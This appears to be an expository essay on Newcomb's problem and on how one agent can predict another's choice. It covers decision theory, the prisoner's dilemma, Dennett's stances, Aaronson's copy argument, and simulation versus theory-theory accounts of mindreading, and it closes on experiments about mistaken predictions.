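# Predicting another agent's choice from shared reasoning instead of detailed simulation

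## Background: choices that depend on a prediction

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice and sets the contents of the opaque box. It puts in $1,000,000 if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows all this when it chooses.

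| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated the rules in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, which he wrote as a guest in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it expects a random choice, so tossing a coin to confuse it does not help. The player and the predictor both know the rules: "You know these facts, he knows you know them and so on."

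A Newcomb-style encounter is any situation in which an agent's payoff depends on another party's prediction of the agent's choice. An ordinary example is applying for credit from a lender who lends only to people she expects to repay.

### The case for each choice

The argument for two-boxing compares the two options within each column of the table. If the million is in the opaque box, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case. One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and under the dominance principle an agent should never choose a dominated option. Nozick imagined that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person has seen, the agent gets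 $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record and relies on expected utility. Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame introduce the idea with a coin bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $3 on tails. With a fair coin, the bet is worth half of $5 minus half of $3, or $1 on average, so an agent who values every dollar equally should accept it.

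Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, worked out the same kind of sum for a predictor who is right nine times in ten:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins easily, and it would still win with a far less accurate predictor.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. But studying raises his chance of passing, and he has treated the result as settled whatever he does. One-boxers can accuse two-boxers of the same error, since the million is very unlikely to be waiting for someone who takes both boxes.

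Nozick answered with a case in which a choice is correlated with a state of the world but has no effect on it. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in one's middle thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. He reasons that if he becomes an academic, he probably has the gene and will die young, so he signs up to play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's career is evidence about who his father is but cannot change it. Nozick did not think the parallel settled the matter, and wrote that anyone who offers such a case must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much less clear.

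This disagreement about evidence and influence separates two theories of rational choice. An agent who follows evidential decision theory asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed the act. It weights each outcome by a conditional probability, the probability of a state S given that it performs act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here U is the utility of an outcome, and the sum runs over all possible states. This calculation produced the figures of $900,000 and $101,000.

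An agent who follows causal decision theory asks what the act would bring about. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981, the agent considers the various hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its act. It keeps the probability of each hypothesis the same for every option:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot influence the contents of the opaque box. If the agent assigns probability p to the million being there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal theory leads to the same choice as the dominance argument.

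The standard objection to causal decision theory is that its followers do worse, since two-boxers who meet a good predictor get $1,000 while one-boxers get a million. Causal decision theorists mostly accept this and reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that someone who expects to meet the predictor would benefit from cultivating a disposition to one-box beforehand, because the predictor would detect it and fill the box. On this view, it is rational to become a one-boxer in advance but still a mistake to one-box when the time comes, which many one-boxers find hard to accept.

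Wolpert and Benford, in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010), trace the conflict to an incomplete description of the problem. The one-boxer assumes that the predictor's method fixes the probability of each prediction given each choice, and that the agent sets only the probability of the choice. The two-boxer assumes that the choice and the prediction are independent. No single situation fits both descriptions, so they conclude that the two sides are filling in the story differently rather than disagreeing about principles. Their analysis is useful, but it has only two variables, the prediction and the choice. Most tellings of the problem suggest a third, the agent's state of mind before either event. If the predictor studies how the agent thinks, and the agent then chooses by thinking that way, the prediction and the choice will match although neither causes the other. The disease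 case has the same structure, and the two theories still disagree when the problem is described this way.

Opinion has stayed divided. Nozick put the problem to many friends and students, and reported that nearly everyone found the answer obvious but that they split almost evenly on which answer was right (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Among the first 148 readers who wrote to Scientific American with a resolution, 89 were for one box and 37 for two. Newcomb himself would have taken one. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Two-boxers also disagree about their reasons. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* gives counterexamples to the causal form of the dominance principle and defends two-boxing on other grounds.

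### The prisoner's dilemma

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, both agents in the prisoner's dilemma have a stake in the outcome, and each has reason to wonder what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes Tanya and Cinque, who have been arrested for robbing a bank and put in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint silence to joint confession.

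*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) replaces the prison terms with Newcomb's sums of money. Each prisoner may take a visible $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate). Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand.

| | Cinque leaves the $1,000 | Cinque takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya leaves the $1,000 | Tanya $1,000,000; Cinque $1,000,000 | Tanya $0; Cinque $1,001,000 |
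| Tanya takes the $1,000 | Tanya $1,001,000; Cinque $0 | Tanya $1,000; Cinque $1,000 |

The prisoners play the game only once, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Defection dominates cooperation for each of them, but if both defect, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 each would get if both cooperated.

Tanya's payoffs in this table are the same as those of the agent in Newcomb's problem, with Cinque's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued that the two are the same problem. He held that the important feature of Newcomb's problem is that the agent cannot affect whether the million comes. The prediction could be made before the choice, at the same time or even later. If Tanya and Cinque think alike, Cinque's choice is some indication of Tanya's, and Newcomb's problem requires nothing more of a predictor.

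Suppose two prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma are psychological twins and know it. According to evidential decision theory, each should cooperate, because a prisoner who cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. Causal decision theory implies that both should defect, because neither choice influences the other. Lewis firmly believed that they should defect, however alike they were.

### What each agent knows about the other

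Tanya can apply the dominance principle using only her own payoffs, without predicting what Cinque will do. A small change to the game makes Cinque's best choice depend on Tanya's, so he needs to predict hers. Suppose he must pay a $2,000 fine if he takes his thousand when Tanya leaves hers. If she leaves hers, he gets $999,000 by taking his and $1,000,000 by leaving it, so he should leave it. If she takes hers, he should still take his, since $1,000 is better than nothing.

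Cinque can work out what Tanya will choose. Her payoffs have not changed, so taking the money still dominates. If Cinque knows this, and knows that Tanya never chooses a dominated option, he can conclude that she will take the money and that he should too. He has predicted her choice from her aims, options and way of reasoning, with no information about her brain. This is a clear example of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires, intentions and character.

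Cinque needed to know something about Tanya, but she needed to know nothing about him. When each agent's best choice depends on the other's, they need to know more about each other. The economist Kaushik Basu illustrates this with an Indian tale in Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*. Monkeys steal a hat seller's stock and carry it up a tree. He throws down his own hat, the monkeys imitate him, and he collects all the hats. Fifty years later his grandson loses his hats in the same way and tries the same trick. One monkey climbs down, takes the hat, slaps him and asks whether he thinks he is the only one with a grandfather. The grandson had predicted what the monkeys would do without considering that they might predict what he would do.

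Philosophers and game theorists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor, Peter, is running late. Each student has heard about the delay privately, so it is mutual knowledge, but each may think that nobody else has heard. Then one student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but the delay becomes common knowledge because each student now knows that the others know, and knows that the others know that too.

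Game theorists usually assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge in this sense, and they have worked out the consequences in some detail. Nozick's "and so on" is a weaker assumption. It makes the rules of Newcomb's problem common knowledge between the agent and the predictor, but it does not imply that the agent knows how the predictor reasons.

### The unspecified predictor

In 1969 Nozick specified the predictor's track record but not its method. He suggested imagining a being from another planet with advanced science. By 1974 the predictor was described as either a graduate student from another planet, who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of terrestrial psychology, or God. These descriptions make it easy to think that the predictor needs superhuman knowledge, and several of Gardner's correspondents objected that no physical being could gather that much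 information.

The payoffs and the two arguments do not require a supernatural predictor. Schmidt-Petri, in a paper first presented in 2001, argues that the problem does not require one either. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma face the same payoffs, so if both try to maximize what they get, they will behave alike. It is then no surprise when one correctly predicts the other's choice.

This argument has a gap. Symmetry might show that two such players will choose alike, but a predictor deciding whether to fill a box has to know which choice they will make. The aim of getting as much money as possible does not settle that, because one-boxers and two-boxers both claim to be pursuing it. Cinque could predict Tanya's choice only because he knew that she would act on a dominance argument. If she had been an evidential decision theorist who believed he was her twin, he might have predicted incorrectly.

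A predictor without a brain scanner must know something about how the chooser thinks, as well as what the chooser wants. Could the predictor foresee the choice just by thinking the problem through as the chooser would? If so, what would each have to know about the other?

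## Predicting a choice without modelling the brain

A predictor using low-level simulation computes what an agent will do from the agent's physical state or full code. A predictor can instead infer the choice from the agent's aims, beliefs, options and way of reasoning, as Cinque did with Tanya. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this high-level prediction could ever be good enough for Newcomb's problem.

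### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Physicists assume the method always works in principle, but it is often impossible in practice.

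Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that an object will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and the predictor then has to use physics.

Someone who takes the *intentional stance* predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. By default, the predictor assumes that the agent believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor also assumes that the agent wants basic things such as survival, food and comfort,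 and whatever it sees as a means to them. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie that the agent has heard. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that standard as the evidence requires.

The intentional stance is folk psychology set out as a procedure, and it is easy to apply too widely. Dennett jokingly described a lectern as believing it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. With people, the stance gives predictions that nobody could get in any other practical way.

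### The Martian and the phone call

Nozick objected to this view by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by following particles, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting or believing anything. Human beliefs might then seem to be just a convenience for observers who are bad at physics.

Dennett replied by imagining a contest between one of these Martians and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. They learn from her side of the conversation that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

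The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after computing an enormous number of physical interactions that the Earthling knows nothing about, such as the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away to avoid hitting another vehicle. The Martian does not understand how the Earthling knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back into the car.

The Earthling predicted the arrival from the caller's desire to get home. If the traffic had been different, the caller would have braked somewhere else and still arrived with the wine. Most disturbances would have changed the car's path but not its destination.

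The Martian misses this pattern. Dennett also describes a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. If the Martian does not see that these would all have been orders for 500 shares, it has missed something real, however accurate its forecasts are. It could rerun its calculations with different finger movements and find that the closing prices stayed the same, but it would need the idea of an order to say what those cases have in common.

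Dennett drew the stronger conclusion that to be a believer is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. By his own account, he had persuaded few people of this. High-level prediction does not depend on this view, and would work just as well if each belief were a particular state of the brain.

### Why a coarse prediction can be enough

High-level prediction can succeed because many physical states lead to the same decision. A toy agent's state might consist of 100 yes-or-no details, three of which settle its choice. A predictor who knows those three can ignore the other 97. The agent has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but the three details have only eight possible combinations.

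More generally, let x be an agent's complete state and D(x) its decision. Let R(x) stand for the aims, beliefs, options and way of reasoning that bear on the decision. High-level prediction works when

D(x) = g(R(x))

for some rule g that the predictor knows. The predictor has to find R(x) and apply g, and never needs the rest of x. Real people fit this only roughly, since tiredness or a lapse of memory can change what they do without changing their reasons. Dennett accepts that the intentional stance gives no clear verdict about people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs.

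Ignoring most of x leaves most of what the agent does unpredicted. The table gives Dennett's examples, with a few details added for the phone call.

| Situation | What the predictor can foresee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A chess position | The move will be one of perhaps half a dozen sensible ones | Which of them the player picks |
| A stock trader at work | She will not buy utilities today | Her exact purchases and sales |
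| A politician's speech | He will side with the unions against his party | The words he uses |
| Mrs Gardner's phone call | A car will arrive within the hour with two people and some wine | The route, the minute of arrival, the label on the bottle |

Similarly, the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend only on whether the agent takes one box or two, so the predictor doesn't need to know when the agent will stop hesitating, what it will say or which hand it will use. The predictor doesn't need to be especially accurate either. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, as many of Gardner's correspondents worked out.

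This also answers one of the physical objections Gardner received. The physicist George Fredericks argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes, and so would have to collect information faster than light. But nearly all of those signals will make no difference to how many boxes the chooser takes, so the predictor can do without them, just as the Earthling did without information about the traffic.

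Not knowing the few features that settle the choice is much more serious. If the line had gone dead before Mrs Gardner mentioned wine, and the Earthling had not noticed, the prediction would have been wrong however much else the Earthling knew about the caller. *Reducing Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another way a prediction can fail. A robot beats someone at the board game Connect 4 thirty-seven times in a row, and the loser concludes that its goal is to win. Someone then blocks the top of the board for a few seconds whenever the robot is about to move. A player who wanted to win would wait, but the robot lets go of its piece and carries on as if it had moved. Assuming that the robot wanted to win gave correct predictions only under normal conditions. Few people have faced a Newcomb predictor, so their behaviour in ordinary life may be a poor guide to what they would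 do if they met one.

### Aaronson's argument that the predictor needs a copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a 2005 blog post, argued that no shortcut of this kind could make a predictor reliable. He repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). It has three premises:

1. A chooser can let the decision depend on anything, however trivial.
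2. A predictor that reliably foresees the decision must therefore be able to foresee anything about the chooser that the decision might depend on.
3. Anything that can predict everything an agent will do is a copy of that agent.

A reliable predictor must therefore contain a copy of the chooser. In the blog post, Aaronson imagines a chooser whose mind wanders from the smug predictor to Andrew, an annoying counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once lectured him about hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" and gets 27. He takes only one box because 27 is odd and taking one box would be an odd thing to do. A predictor could hardly have foreseen this without following the whole train of thought.

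Aaronson calls the problem of predicting the choice "you-complete". He borrows the term from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also let you solve every other problem in the class. He argues that a method for predicting the box choice would likewise let you predict everything else about the chooser. The third premise rests on a definition of "you" as anything that can predict your future behaviour. Aaronson compares this with arithmetic, where a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

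If the argument is right, it gives even causal decision theorists a reason to one-box. A chooser who knows that the predictor is running a copy of her cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice determines what goes into the real opaque box. Suppose that she gives probability q to being the copy and cares only about what the original receives. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the copy and costs $1,000 if she is not, so she should one-box whenever

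q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

This holds for any q above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Radford Neal reached the same conclusion independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), because he thought measuring and simulating the brain was the only plausible way to predict choices accurately. He says the simulation has to be conscious, and the simulated chooser has to care about the real one or about some cause that both would give the money to. If high-level prediction is accurate enough, there may be no conscious copy, in which case this reason for one-boxing disappears.

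### Testing the premises

In a comment on the blog post, a reader called Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the chooser takes, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the choice could depend on any memory or feeling the chooser wanted to use. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a decision on any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor has to foresee the choice and anything else the choice might depend on.

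But although choosers can decide by counting letters, most of them think about the money. The second premise holds only for a predictor that has to be right about everything a chooser might do. To have a good record, a predictor needs to be right only about what choosers usually do. If one chooser in ten decides by trivia, and the predictor is right about half of these and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, far above the threshold of 50.05%. However, someone who knows that he is deciding by trivia should not rely on that average, because the predictor does no better than chance on people like him.

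Aaronson describes a predictor that has played hundreds of games without a mistake. This record does not show that the predictor is infallible, because one that erred in 1% of games would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 games without an error.

Elsewhere, Aaronson accepts that people are partly predictable. He notes that the chief executive of General Motors is extremely unlikely to come to work naked tomorrow. He compares predicting people to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No method can solve it for every program, but the answer is easy to find for most programs that people actually write. The analogy is a good one, and it counts against his second premise, because a predictor can do well on the choosers it actually meets without being able to handle every possible one.

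Aaronson is writing about free will in that essay, and he thinks partial predictability proves little about it. He imagines a machine that can predict which socks people will put on but regularly fails to predict their most important decisions. High-level prediction tends to have the opposite weakness. It works best when an agent has strong reasons for one option, and poorly when the agent is choosing between two equally good pairs of socks. Aaronson cites an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60% of the time. If the person had no reason to prefer either button, the Earthling could only have guessed. Someone who finds the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing equally convincing is hard to predict for the same reason, and a small detail may well decide the choice.

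A predictor can also handle some choosers who do decide by trivia. In the discussion of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, readers suggested basing the choice on a distant astronomical event, or on a digit in the exponent of the fiftieth Mersenne prime (a prime number one less than a power of two). A reader called Pengvado replied that if the chooser can work out the digit, so can the predictor, provided it knows which problem the chooser will use. The predictor can do this without a copy of the chooser. The letters at Camp Kirkville are a harder case because the chooser invents the rule on the spot from private memories.

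The predictor may not have to solve such cases. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects a random choice, and it could treat choices based on trivia the same way. It would only have to recognize the kind of person who decides this way. Similarly, the lender in the earlier example can turn down applicants she cannot predict. Choosers who want the million then have a good reason not to decide by trivia, which makes them easier to predict.

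Aaronson himself has described predictors that don't need a copy of the chooser. In the same discussion, he supposed that each predictor receives a signal about whether the chooser is a one-boxer, and that the signal is wrong with probability η. If everyone were a one-boxer, predictors would get lazy and fill every box, and choosers would then get more money by taking both. He left readers to calculate the resulting proportion of two-boxers, which is η if the population starts out as all one-boxers. Suppose the signal is wrong 10% of the time. While fewer than 10% of people are two-boxers, most people whom the signal marks as two-boxers are really one-boxers, so predictors do better by ignoring it and filling every box. Two-boxing then spreads. Once it passes 10%, predictors start acting on the signal, one-boxers do much better than two-boxers, and two-boxing declines again.

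Aaronson's first premise does identify a real limit. An agent that sincerely wants to be unpredictable, and has a way to be, can defeat high-level prediction. The simplest way is to toss a coin. A predictor who knows everything about the agent's aims and reasoning will learn only that it is going to toss a coin. (An agent that works out the prediction in order to defy it raises a separate problem.)

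Unpredictability is expensive in Newcomb's problem. Aaronson considers a predictor that knows the probability p with which the agent will one-box, and that fills the opaque box with the same probability. The agent's expected payoff is

p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000

which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. A fair coin gives $500,500, about half of what a certain one-boxer gets. Under Nozick's rule the opaque box would be empty, and the coin would be worth only $500.

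People who try to behave randomly without a coin may still be predictable. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked, then tried to predict each press. It only checked which key had usually followed the same last few presses, but it was right about 70% of the time.

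## Using one's own reasoning to predict another's

High-level prediction requires a rule for deriving an agent's decision from its aims, beliefs and options. Nobody has written down such a rule for people, yet people predict one another well enough to merge in traffic and keep appointments. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people do this.

The older account is theory-theory. Its supporters hold that people have a body of information about how minds work and apply it to particular cases, much as they apply what they know about moving objects when they catch a ball. Most of this information is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it. The philosophers Stich and Nichols add in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* that some of it may be wrong.

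The rival account is simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s. On their view, a person can use her own ability to make decisions to predict someone else's, without a description of how people decide. She can suppose that she has the other person's beliefs and aims, reason from them as she would from her own, and see what she decides.

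Nichols, Stich and colleagues give an example in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that both theory-theory and simulation theory can explain. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta, and he has just learned that Maria is Italian. You have to predict whether he will say that Maria likes pasta. According to theory-theory, you consult what you tacitly know about how people draw inferences. According to simulation theory, you suppose that what Sven believes is true, draw the conclusion yourself, and attribute it to him. Both methods give the right answer, so correct predictions do little to show which theory is true, and much of the debate has therefore been about incorrect ones.

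### An off-line simulation step by step

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, describe how simulation would work for predicting whether someone will accept a job. To fill in some details, suppose Omar wants to know whether his friend Ruth will take a job in another city.

1. Omar gathers what he knows about Ruth. The new job pays a third more, but it is 300 miles from her father, who depends on her.
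2. He supposes that he has her beliefs and desires, at the strength she has them. Omar himself would move tomorrow for the money, so he has to set that preference aside.
3. He reasons from these suppositions and notices things that he had not listed. The extra pay would cover a carer, for example, but Ruth's father hates having strangers in the house.
4. He reaches a decision, which is to turn the job down.
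5. He does not act on this decision, since nobody has offered him a job. He predicts that Ruth will turn hers down, and he stops supposing that he has her beliefs.

Simulation theorists call this off-line simulation because the reasoning doesn't lead to action as it usually would. The prediction will be correct if Omar starts from Ruth's beliefs and desires and reasons the way she does.

People can sometimes predict another person's conclusion by reasoning about the same problem, without pretending to have that person's beliefs and desires. Stich can predict what answer Nichols will get when adding 123, 456 and 789 by doing the sum himself. Stich and Nichols readily accept that people make predictions this way. They doubt that people can also run their decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires, which takes extra mental equipment that doing a sum does not.

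Stich might do the sum by adding the columns from right to left while Nichols adds 123 and 789 first. Their brains are doing different things, but both will get 1,368 as long as each step of reasoning is sound. Similarly, Omar has to reproduce the considerations that settle Ruth's decision, but not her neurons or her passing thoughts, so he doesn't need the full copy that Aaronson described. His prediction will fail, though, if Ruth decides by counting the letters in the company's name.

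In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) argues that it is a mistake to treat the dispute between simulation theory and theory theory as one about hidden mechanisms. She imagines someone who can disconnect her own heart, feed it pretend inputs and read off the result. When asked what happens to another person's heart after three flights of stairs, this person answers that it speeds up to 120 beats a minute. Her answers depend on the structure of her heart just as they would depend on the statements of a good theory of hearts, so on a common definition of tacit knowledge, she has a tacit theory of hearts. A mind that someone uses off-line would count as a tacit theory of minds for the same reason, and the two accounts would no longer disagree.

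### Co-cognition

Heal's own thesis is about people's abilities. *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (Heal, 2009; first published in 1998) calls thinking about the same subject matter as another person "co-cognition". Heal claims that, in ordinary cases, we have to use co-cognition to work out what someone will conclude from beliefs we already know they hold. To predict what an investor will conclude about shares, you have to think about shares. A lifelong vegetable grower who knows nothing about shares will not get far, however well he understands people.

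Heal concedes a good deal to theory-theory, accepting that people may well know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires lead to actions. But Omar cannot predict from these truths alone what Ruth's particular beliefs about her father, her salary and the distance will lead her to do. Heal argues that he has to consider those thoughts himself and work out how they bear on one another.

Her main reason comes from the frame problem in artificial intelligence. In its broad sense, this is the problem of working out which of the many things an agent knows are relevant to a question, without checking them all. Almost anything could matter to Ruth's decision, including a rail strike, a neighbour's kindness or the date of a hospital appointment, but each matters only in combination with other facts. For example, the neighbour's kindness makes moving easier if he is staying, but makes no difference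 if he is about to move away.

To predict Ruth's decision, a stored theory would have to specify in advance which facts are relevant to every such question, how much each one counts, and when an exception applies. Nobody has produced such a theory for reasoning in general, yet theory-theorists would have to say that everybody learned one as a small child and knows it tacitly. Omar doesn't need one because he can already notice what matters when he thinks about jobs and families. He can use that ability to predict Ruth's decision without being able to explain how it works.

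Heal presents this argument as a sketch and does not claim to have proved that such a theory is impossible. It is still a good argument against the idea that people predict one another entirely from stored rules. It is less effective against a mixed view like the one Stich and Nichols describe. On that view, a predictor might use her own reasoning to work out what someone will believe, and then apply a tacit theory to work out what he will do.

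Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, look for a case in which someone predicts a belief without co-cognition. Pam belongs to a New Age religion, and Jack, an atheist, understands none of its vocabulary. Jack hears that Pam holds three beliefs about Sam's "karma", his "kong" and a hostile "bekong", but he can't tell whether she also believes that Sam will lose his "Clear". He then learns four more of her beliefs, which connect these words, and works out that she does, though he still doesn't know what the words mean. In a further version, even the words for "and" and "if" are foreign to him, and he relies on a report that believers who accept one pattern of sentence for three days come to accept another.

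The example shows that co-cognition is not strictly necessary. But Jack succeeds only because someone has picked out exactly the beliefs he needs, and picking them out is the hard part of the problem Heal describes. Nichols and Stich agree that people co-cognize all the time and usually couldn't manage without it. They say this is obvious and that no theory-theorist has ever denied it.

They also correct Heal's explanation of why co-cognition succeeds, which was that people's thoughts tend to follow the real connections between things. For example, Pam and Sam share a religion that is entirely false, yet each can predict what the other will infer about a kong. A predictor has to think about the subject in the same way as the other person, but their shared view can be wrong. So a predictor in Newcomb's problem can foresee a choice without knowing whether one-boxing or two-boxing is rational.

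Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, argue that simulation theorists have not explained how a predictor knows which information matters to someone else. Their example is a standard test for young children. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the green one. Nearly everyone over five says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, although nothing in the story rules out that he knows his mother always keeps food in the green one. People agree because they fill the gaps in the story with the same assumptions.

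On their account, people learn these assumptions by dealing with one another over many years, and can then rely on them when alone. Two people can therefore predict each other without having similar minds, if they have learned to treat the same things as plausible and appropriate. They cite a study by Lee and colleagues, in which 2,612 adolescents and adults interpreted nine stories by people from varied backgrounds. Participants did better on stories by people who resembled them, but the resemblance mattered least for those with the best scores, so the best predictors can evidently do more than consult their own reactions.

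This helps explain how Omar knows which of Ruth's circumstances to think about. But Apperly and colleagues also judge an interpretation's success by whether other people would accept it, and that standard does not apply to Newcomb-style encounters. A predictor who expects one-boxing is wrong if the chooser takes both boxes, even if every onlooker would have made the same prediction.

### Experiments on mistaken predictions

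Suppose people's decisions sometimes have causes that nobody would expect. People who predict by applying a theory will get these decisions wrong, because the theory leaves the causes out. A prediction made by simulation should still be correct, because the unexpected cause should affect the predictor's own reasoning too. Stich and Nichols (1992) used this contrast to argue against simulation theory in *Folk Psychology*, and they and their colleagues then tested it.

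Stich and Nichols began with a finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few days before the Super Bowl, she sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. Some people chose their ticket and others had no choice. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen their own asked for more than four times as much as the others. Stich and Nichols read a description of this experiment to a group of students, who predicted no significant difference. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris replied that the students had heard about both groups at once and had only a minute or two to imagine a wait of several days, so they had probably started from the wrong pretend beliefs.

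Nichols and colleagues designed a new study to answer this objection. They told 30 people that the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical and that the reward for taking part was entry in a lottery with a $30 prize. The experimenter handed a ticket to 15 of them and let the other 15 choose one of three tickets. After about five minutes of judging sentences, each person said how much they would sell their ticket back for.

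The researchers then filmed an actor going through the same procedure in two versions, which differed only in whether he chose his ticket. One group of 38 observers watched him choose a ticket, another group of 39 watched him receive one, and both groups predicted the price he would ask.

| Average price | No choice of ticket | Choice of ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in Langer's office pool | $1.96 | $8.67 |
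| Asked in the new study | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Predicted by observers | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Predicted, leaving out answers above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the two groups of observers was statistically significant. The same observers did much better at predicting the actor's answers about grammar. They were right 84% of the time when scored against the researchers' own judgements. This fits Harris's suggestion that people predict such answers by asking themselves whether the sentence sounds right.

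The ticket result is weaker than it looks. A few observers gave absurdly high prices, and without those observers the predictions differed in the right direction, by $1.15 compared with a real difference of $4.69. A lack of statistical significance does not show that the observers expected no difference. Another research group also failed to reproduce the original effect. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, answered that their own ticket-holders did show the effect and that the observers, who saw everything relevant on the tape, failed to predict it. But if the effect among those 30 people was a fluke, the observers had no real effect to predict.

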